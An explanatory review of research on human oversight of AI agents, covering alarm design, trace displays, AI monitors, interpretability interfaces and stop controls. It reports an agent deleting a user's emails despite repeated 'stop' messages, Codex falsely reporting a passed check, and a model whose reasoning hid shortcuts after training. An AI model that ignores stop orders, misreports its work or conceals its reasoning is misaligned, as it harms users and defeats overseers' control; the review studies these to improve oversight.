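Adding a detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader. When the agent gave a reason for changing the route, such as dense fog ahead, people were less complacent and chose better routes than when it gave none. When the display also showed that the report was an hour old, their performance fell to about the same level as with no reason. The age of a report is ambiguous, since fog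 may or may not clear in an hour. People also reported more trust in the agent in the two conditions where they performed worse, so higher trust does not by itself indicate better oversight.

### What the reviews found

Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found that showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but showing further information sometimes made performance worse. The results on trust conflicted. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the agent's decisions more when the display included reasons and uncertainty than when it showed only the plan. In another experiment, showing predictions raised trust, but the gain was no longer significant when the display also included uncertainty.

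van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found an overall trend in favour of transparency, with many exceptions. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and some of these found no improvement. Only two showed a higher workload, one of them through longer eye fixations on the display. Twelve used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, so the results may not carry over well to professionals.

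In one comparison in the review, licensed nuclear operators responded faster and detected more deviations when information about the automation appeared next to the components it controlled. When separate displays showed the activities of an agent running the whole plant, operators detected fewer deviations and checked the system less. The automation also differed between the two cases, so layout may not fully explain the results. Still, they are a reason to be wary of putting information about an agent's activities in a separate panel.

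Later experiments suggest that transparency depends on people having the time and capacity to use it.

- *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that more transparency did not make decisions more accurate, and that people checked the automation less.
- In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people used automated advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. A more transparent display helped in general, but it did not offset the effect of time pressure.
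- *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only for people who scored higher on a measure of attention.

Some evidence also comes from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship's navigators information from a system that plans how to avoid collisions and running aground. The related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and performance but none on workload.

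Together, the experiments support showing a short reason and a concrete prediction. They give less support to the idea that a more transparent display helps people catch more errors, so designers need to measure how often people catch errors separately from accuracy.

### Why watching fails when little goes wrong

In most of these experiments, the automation was often wrong and participants knew a decision was coming, whereas a supervisor watching a good agent may wait hours for a single error.

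The decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, although the signal had not changed and they had nothing else to do.

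People miss more of an automated system's failures when they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People detected only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. When they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. Parasuraman and his colleagues called the failure to check under several tasks complacency. Someone who does other work while using an AI agent with consistent reliability is in much the same position as the people who did several tasks with the constant system.

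People miss more errors when errors are rare, even when they are actively looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people learned to give up quickly because "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer. Reading an agent's trace is a different task, so the percentages may not transfer, but a supervisor who rarely finds errors has the same reason to stop looking early.

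Giving a bored supervisor more to do can keep them alert, but it also draws their attention away from the agent. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes performance as best at moderate workload, with more errors at either extreme.

### The Uber crash

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report describes failures in the display, the alert, the operator's monitoring and the organisation.

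The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. The operator received no warning during this time. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator braked only after the car hit her.

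The operator had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and blamed Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

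The alert came far too late to make up for the lapse in attention. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which drivers often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. A design that relies on an alert therefore has to give a distracted person time to understand what is happening. This is easier with software than with a car, because an agent can often pause while somebody looks. The invoice agent, for example, could wait an hour without harming anyone.

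### The arithmetic of alarms

Uber delayed its alert because it was worried about false alarms, which are a problem for any detector of rare events. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of the harmful actions but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It classifies about 95% of all the actions correctly. But it flags 9 harmful actions and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the alarms the supervisor gets are real.

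In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, C the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pC / (pC + (1 − p)F)

The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 59 | 9 (15%) |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 60 | 10 (17%) |
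| 10 | 90% | 1% | 19 | 9 (48%) |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 51 | 1 (2%) |

Catching every harmful action barely increases the share of alarms that are real, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 1% roughly triples it. As agents get safer, that share falls for the same detector, because there is less harm to find.

A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. Here it reduces the number of actions a supervisor must check to find a harmful one from an average of 100 to between six and seven. At a minute each, 59 checks take about an hour, which may be well worth it to stop nine leaks.

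### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The detector above helps only if the supervisor checks its alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, interrupted people at another task with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most people's response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine. A supervisor who did the same with this detector would check about 9 of its 59 alarms. If they could not tell in advance which were real, they would find one or two of the harmful actions. Together, the detector and supervisor would catch about 14% of harmful actions, compared with the 90% that the detector flags.

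This is the "cry wolf" effect, and repeated permission prompts wear down attention in a similar way. Saghafian and colleagues likewise recommend avoiding excessive caution in emergency braking for cars, so that drivers stay vigilant.

People also respond to the absence of an alert. Of the roughly 941 actions that the detector does not flag, one is harmful. An unflagged action is about a tenth as likely to be harmful as an action was without the detector, so the supervisor can reasonably give these actions less attention. But the supervisor is then unlikely to find the harmful action that the detector missed. Adding a detector can therefore lower the supervisor's own catch rate even while the combined rate improves.

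### What graded alarms change

A graded alarm has several levels, such as "possible" and "likely", instead of a single warning. Suppose the same detector sorts its 59 alarms into two groups (the counts are again invented).

| Alarm level | Alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Possible | 48 | 3 (6%) |

The detector has caught no more harmful actions, but a supervisor with ten minutes to spare now knows where to start. However, people may ignore the lower level altogether, which here would mean missing three more harmful actions.

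Experiments on graded information have had mixed results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites work by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people performed better with graded alarms than with simple ones, and work by Bartlett and McCarley in which graded advice on a visual task did not help. Participants in the Wiczorek and Manzey studies also had a second task to do, so grading may matter most when there is little time to check.

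The 2024 experiment also tested grading directly. About half of the students saw whether the adviser was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). When it was less confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. The information shifted their decision threshold without changing their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′), so it gave them no overall advantage.

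The same paper contrasts this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time and low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots who were shown the confidence level were less likely to accept wrong advice, and some rejected all low-confidence advice. That strategy works when such advice is usually wrong. If it were right 60% of the time, rejecting it all would do more harm than good, because someone who cannot check the advice would be right more often by accepting it.

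Alarm levels are therefore most useful when they differ enough to call for different responses. In the invented example, a "likely" alarm could pause the agent and interrupt the supervisor, while "possible" alarms could wait in a list for the next break, as long as the agent holds the flagged actions until somebody has checked them.

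## Do explanations and records of reasoning help a supervisor find errors?

A supervisor who responds to an alarm or returns to a finished task has to work out whether anything went wrong, and the output alone may not reveal it. For example, a price of $212 looks the same whether an agent found it on a website or guessed it. Many interfaces therefore also show a record of the system's actions, the system's own account of its reasons or, more rarely, readings of the model's internal states.

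### Actions, stated reasons and internal readings

A record of actions lists the tools that an agent used, the inputs it gave them and the results they returned. If the software that runs the tools writes this record, the supervisor can be fairly sure that the invoice agent opened the vendor's note and then wrote rows to report.csv. The record doesn't show why the agent chose those rows, and it rarely shows what the agent left undone. The supervisor also needs to read it carefully, since a listed action may not have been completed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful rule in its instructions for labelling traces, which is that a tool call without a confirmed result proves only an attempt.

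An account of reasons is text that the model writes about its own work, such as "including line items because the vendor's note requests them". It can lead the supervisor to the cause of an error much faster than a list of actions can. However, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) points out that such text may not match the process that produced the action.

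Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A supervisor who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

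Internal readings come from interpretability research, which studies the patterns of activity inside a model. They don't depend on what the model writes, so they could in principle reveal a reason that the written account omits. But a reading only shows that a pattern occurred, and someone still has to work out what it means and whether it affected the output.

Most agents' traces mix actions with stated reasons, and experiments on traces usually test the two together.

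### Errors that people missed in an ordinary trace

Magentic-UI is a research interface from Microsoft for an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and works with files. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The user can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with it, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who already knew about agents.

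In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

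These are joint failures of the agent and the person, who could change the plan and try again. In the pizza task, one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed the log although the browser showed only two.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which was the most common cause of error. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

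Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after other work. Many focused on the final answer and opened the trace only if something looked unlikely. This saves time, but it cannot catch a guessed price that leads to a plausible total. Some participants had doubts but did not pursue them. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

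What counted as an error also varied. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. Others changed the task after seeing the results. Supervisors may therefore not fully settle on a standard until they have results to judge, which makes it hard for a designer to decide in advance what a trace should emphasise.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

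For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation design was a short text that gave the answer, its justification and an outline of the process, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a question about the cost of a museum membership, for instance, one assumption might be that the family would bring no guests.

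Twelve people used each design to judge three finished tasks, two of which the agent had got wrong. They could always open the full trace as well. Eight of them had taken part in the first study.

| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time | Average rank for preference | Average rank for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s | 2.75 | 3.25 |
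| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full trace | not tested alone | not tested alone | not tested alone | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Participants were best at finding errors with the specification, but they also took the longest with it, partly because they kept returning to the full trace to understand how the agent had reached its answer. They returned to it eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. Participants liked the full trace least but ranked it first for checking because of its detail.

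The order of the designs is less certain than the percentages suggest. The scores of 39% and 65% represent 9 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design also had its own tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so the specification showed a tick for a requirement that the agent had falsely reported meeting.

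### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Selecting a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

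Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (new average − old average) / pooled standard deviation

J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Before rounding, that is 41.2 seconds less with the new interface, and the pooled standard deviation is 61.7. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, and multiplying by J brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

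| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all tasks | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when they missed one | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time includes zero, so the gain in speed may be due to chance, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the same few people each made several judgments.

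The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the old interface. With so few judgments, 13 out of 24 is compatible with a true catch rate between about 35% and 72%. The study therefore can't rule out that the new interface makes people better or worse at catching errors.

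The rise in confidence is the more worrying result. With the old interface, people were about equally confident whether they had caught an error (3.5) or missed one (3.6). With the new one, they were more confident when they had missed an error (4.8) than when they had caught it (4.2). Someone who asked for a second opinion only when in doubt would therefore tend not to ask for one when they had missed an error.

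Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were partly to blame, since they were prominent and sometimes wrong. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and overlook an error elsewhere. Accuracy may have been similar because many people used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have reduced the influence of either display. They might not do this at work. Several said they would want a much lighter check in everyday use.

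### Why a reasonable-looking process persuades people

Participants in the second study often defended a wrong judgment by saying the agent's approach made sense. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that an answer is right. For example, an agent that guesses an aquarium's youth price may still open the aquarium's website, look for prices, multiply them and compare the totals. A display of the process helps a supervisor find errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose 70% of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to only 71%.

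Reviewing the process works when the plan itself is faulty. One participant caught an error because the task required checking whether the writer of a review had a child, and the agent never did. Another said they double-checked whenever the agent's path differed from the one they would have taken. But when a single step goes wrong in execution, a summary of the plan leaves that step out, which may be why the flowchart did worst on wrong answers.

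Just seeing evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the information they would have looked for. Long explanations seem to have a similar effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe a plausible explanation without closely examining its accuracy or logic.

A trace also keeps the reader's attention on the steps the agent took. One participant could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. Participants praised the list of assumptions because it pointed to choices the agent could have made differently. Some also wanted the display to separate information that contradicted a requirement from information the agent had failed to find.

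### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Before agents were common, researchers had already found that explanations could mislead people, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises the main findings. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reduced this overreliance in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with designs that made people think before accepting the advice, but people liked those designs less.

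Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that such results occur because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. An explanation therefore helps only if checking the advice takes less effort than doing the task. "I compared all six invoices with their purchase orders" doesn't help, because a reader who wants to be sure has to compare them all again. A reader can quickly check "Invoice 4 is for $900 and its purchase order is for $600" if it comes with a link to both documents. By this standard, the Magentic-UI trace was probably not much help, because participants spent almost four minutes on each answer and many repeated the task anyway.

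Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the argument fairly directly in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which about 30% were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and the rest saw an AI explanation. The same model wrote the answers and explanations, but participants were told that a different AI would check each answer. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

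| What people could consult | Time per answer | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 s | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 s | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The three kinds of support differed greatly in the share of errors people caught, although the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. People who read explanations were the fastest but missed more than half of the errors. They were as confident as the others and had more trust in the system that had produced the answers.

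The signal detection measure d′ is about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations. People who read explanations were therefore almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who read the article or the paragraphs. The main change was that they were much more willing to judge an answer correct, which is undesirable if missing an error is far worse than making a needless check.

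The result supports the argument about the effort of checking, but it also shows that an explanation can be easy to read without making the answer easy to check. The explanation took the least effort to read, but readers had no access to the article and could judge only whether the explanation was convincing. The paragraphs let them compare the answer with the source in less time than the full article took, though an extract is useful only if it contains the passages needed to check the answer. For longer answers that drew on several parts of an article, accuracy was higher with the full article than with explanations. It also seemed higher than with the paragraphs, though that difference could have been chance.

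The 40% figure may not apply everywhere, for two reasons. First, Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, though it sometimes argued against the wrong answers anyway. A model told to argue both for and against an answer might mislead people less, and Irons and colleagues cite promising results for that approach. Second, the participants were members of the public with little stake in the outcome, and a professional who has to answer for the data may check more carefully.

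Where the evidence appears also matters. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which people clicked on the sources behind an AI system's answer only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, the evidence was in the same window as the answer, one click away. Each of the 208 participants saw a fact-checking system's verdicts on eight claims, along with how certain the system was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the system's level of certainty.

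Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information in every condition, including when the advice was wrong. They used it less when they also had an explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate. The more they trusted the system, the more they relied on explanations and the less they relied on the evidence. Making the evidence easier to access does not solve this problem, because the people who most need to check it may feel the least need to.

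For the invoice agent, these experiments favour showing the supervisor the relevant rows of report.csv next to the totals-only rule, rather than a paragraph on why the file is suitable. The same choice between evidence and explanation arises when an agent asks for permission to act.

### Choices that the agent did not mention

A display can make a known question easier to answer, but supervisors often don't know which question to ask. For example, people who compared annual passes with daily tickets hadn't asked the agent to assume anything about where the family lived, so they might not have thought to check for such an assumption. One solution is to have another AI model read the trace and point out the choices a person should review.

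*AgentMonBench* (October 2026), a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, measures how well AI monitors do this in software projects. It does not test human supervisors. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents that describe a set of programs. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the remaining document doesn't mention, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
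- SilentSwap contains 500 small changes that make a program depart from its documentation while all of its existing tests still pass. One example replaces exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what a score measures.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something that a coding agent had decided. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

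Eight AI models acting as monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the original traces in FeedbackTrace. Sun and colleagues then reorganised the traces with a program that groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported, and links each item to its source. This raised the range to 37% to 61%. The gains were larger when the monitors had to locate the changed code in SilentSwap. For three of the monitors, the average success rate on the original traces fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

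Every example in this main test contained something to find. In a separate test, half of the examples contained nothing to find, and the monitors had to decide whether to alert the user. These are the results for FeedbackTrace with the reorganised traces.

| Monitor | Alerts when there was a decision to report | Alerts when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
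| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Luna had an excellent catch rate, but it raised an alert almost every time. If one session in ten contained a decision worth reporting, about 11% of Luna's alerts would be real, compared with 27% of GLM-5.3's. A supervisor would soon learn to ignore Luna's alerts. These figures probably understate what such monitors can do, because the models did little or no reasoning before they answered.

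Like the human participants, the monitors mostly had trouble recognising what mattered rather than getting access to it. Among the failures that Sun and colleagues analysed, the monitor had the necessary evidence in view in roughly three quarters or more of those in SpecGAP and all of those in FeedbackTrace.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a set of reviews that the agent had to carry out on its own work. On each of five research tasks, they compared one run with the reviews to one without. In one task, a new version of a text classifier got 90 of 120 test items right, against 86 for the old version. Without the reviews, Codex chose the new version and reported an improvement. With them, it found that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from the test items, told the user and kept the old version. In another task, Codex reported that a check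 of a connection to an outside service had passed, but the review found that the program had reused a stored response and never contacted the service.

The reviews revealed the hidden problem in all five tasks. Each task had only one run of each kind, so this is evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how often. The method also relies on the agent to report honestly on itself, which an agent that wanted to hide something might not do.

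### Showing a supervisor the model's internal state

Several recent displays use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active for only a few inputs. Another AI model usually writes a short label for each feature based on the inputs that activate it. A supervisor can then read the labels instead of the raw numbers.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an interface of this kind for judging whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. Next to the verdict, it lists the features that pushed the decision most strongly each way. For each feature, it shows a label, a score for how well the label fits, the feature's contribution to the verdict and the number of times the feature appeared in human and AI training texts. It also highlights the words that activated each feature. A reader who saw that a verdict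 depended on a feature for, say, unusual punctuation could reasonably discount the verdict. The listed contributions are closer to checkable evidence than a written justification is, because they come from the calculation that produced the verdict.

The labels are a weak point because an AI model produces them. *DECODE* (2026) presents a display that lets people examine how the labels are produced and find out why a label is wrong. Case studies with three experts identified the main source of such failures. A supervisor who relies on internal readings may therefore need a way to check the labels as well.

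Internal readings may be better suited to finding patterns of error than to stopping a single bad action. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers met participants by video for two hours and taught them to use SAEfarer, a tool that lists each feature with its error rate, how often it is active and an example text. Participants then had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles, with questions such as which features accompanied its mistakes. Somebody who found that one feature accompanied many errors could send every article that activates it to a person for checking. This systemic oversight allows far more time than a supervisor has when an agent is about to send a file.

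Research on these displays seems to be at an earlier stage than research on written explanations. Case studies and guided exploration can show whether experts can use a tool, but not how many more errors they catch with it. That would require an experiment like the one by Irons and colleagues, in which reviewers judge the same outputs with and without the internal readings. The readings might not help, because a row of precise-looking feature scores could reassure people just as the green ticks did.

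## What does it take to stop, correct or take over from a system?

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) classifies interventions, by which he means temporary changes that a person makes to an automated process. For example, the driver of a car that parks itself can pause it while children walk past. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can take the wheel or tell the car to turn back further from the tree. The car then goes on parking itself.

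The taxonomy has six levels and covers both continuous control, as in a car, and decisions about single cases, as in a warehouse that orders goods automatically.

| Level | What the person does | Example in continuous control | Example in case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system for a time | Parking stops until the children have passed | An order waits until a storm is over |
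| 2 | Takes detailed control, or changes one decision | The driver steers past a construction site | A clerk changes the quantity in one order |
| 3 | Changes data, limits or rules for the present run | The car goes slower through beautiful scenery | Certain goods lose their priority |
| 4 | Makes a change to find out what happens | A higher alarm limit on the heating, to see if the warning was needed | A different route, to see if deliveries get faster |
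| 5 | Changes how the system will act later | Less watering for the next few days | Some types of order wait for a supplier's new warranties |
| 6 | Influences several linked processes | Several appliances wait for solar power | One order waits for a court ruling that also affects other deliveries |

The levels rise with the amount of planning required. Herrmann derived them from a theory of how people plan and monitor their actions, and he did not test them. He points out that nobody has built a complete intervention interface for researchers to study. The ranking is doubtful in at least one place. Taking the wheel of a moving car is ranked at level 2 because it needs little planning, but it can require more skill and attention than any of the interventions ranked above it.

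Herrmann's levels do not include stopping a system permanently, because his interventions always end with the system resuming its work. He treats undo as a feature that every intervention interface should offer. When permanent stopping and undo are included, the main kinds of control differ most in what remains after they are used.

| Kind of control | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Pause | The work done so far stands, and the system can continue from the same point |
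| Stop | Half-finished work stays half finished, and somebody has to restart the system |
| Edit an output | One result is right, but the system will decide the next case as before |
| Redirect | The system continues under a new instruction, and its earlier steps stand |
| Take over | The person does the work until they hand it back |
| Undo | The work is back at an earlier point, but the system may repeat the error if it is still running |

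If the user stops the invoice agent after it has posted three of six invoices, the accounts are left incomplete, and an agent that restarts from the beginning may post the first three twice. Herrmann observes that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly, and let a doubtful process run instead. A pause is less disruptive, so a supervisor can use it on suspicion alone.

For any of these controls, the supervisor needs at least a command path that works whatever the system is doing, the authority to use it, a safe state for the system to stop in, knowledge of the system's current mode, and enough time to act.

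### A stop command that does not depend on the model

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, could not stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

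This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. OpenClaw then compressed the older text to make room, a step called compaction, and Yue said that her instruction was lost in the process. That may not be the full explanation, because she had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

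Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, describes Yue's screenshot of her conversation with the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes. Windows Central reports that the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by then.

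OpenClaw did have a stop command. Somebody replying to Yue, quoted by PC Gamer (2026), pointed out that the word "stop" would have ended the run, but she never sent it on its own. The code for a later change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows the old triggers: "/stop", or one of the words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt" alone. "STOP OPENCLAW" was not on the list, so OpenClaw handled it as an ordinary message to the model. The web version of the chat also had a stop button, but Yue was using a messaging app.

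By default, OpenClaw held ordinary messages sent during a run and delivered them together when it ended, according to its *Command Queue* (2026), a design document from January. If Yue's copy still used that default, the model may not have received her messages while it was deleting. Her setting is not public, so the model may instead have received them and carried on.

Either way, Yue was sending requests, which are text that the model has to interpret. A request works only if the software delivers it in time and the model recognises it as an order that overrides the task. She needed a switch that acts on the program running the model, because that works even if the model has lost or misunderstood the instruction. Ending the processes on the Mac mini worked this way, but she had to be in the same room to do it. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox through her email account might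 also have worked, and she could probably have done that from her phone.

OpenClaw (2026) added more stop phrases in a test version released just after the incident. It now recognises "do not do that" and "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks. Under the current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, three of Yue's four messages would end the run. A stop phrase must still be the whole message to work, so "stop deleting my emails" would go to the model.

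Requests also arrive sooner than they used to. OpenClaw has passed new messages to a running agent by default since a release on 29 April, according to changelogs-info (2026), a site that collects release notes. But OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that it does so only after the current group of tool calls finishes. If one of those calls runs a script that empties the inbox, the message arrives too late to stop it.

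Some of OpenClaw's work also continues outside the run. To end a background process that the agent has started, the user has to ask the agent to run a command, so stopping the process again depends on the agent acting on a request. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference* describes another agent, in which the "/stop" command ends all background processes and separate commands add a message to the queue or steer the current run. This is better because the user doesn't have to guess what the software will do with a message. A permanent stop button would be better still for somebody who is panicking.

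### Authority and a safe place to stop

An override is of little use if people are afraid to use it. Herrmann argues that many employees will reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects them when they do. In his example, a plant operator receives an automated warning that a pump needs replacing. She may have good reason to think that the pump will last, but if she ignores the warning and the pump fails, she is likely to be blamed. Herrmann wants managers to set out who may intervene and under what conditions, and to inform anyone else affected by an intervention. For instance, if a homeowner overrides a burglar alarm, the security company needs a way to confirm that the homeowner did it.

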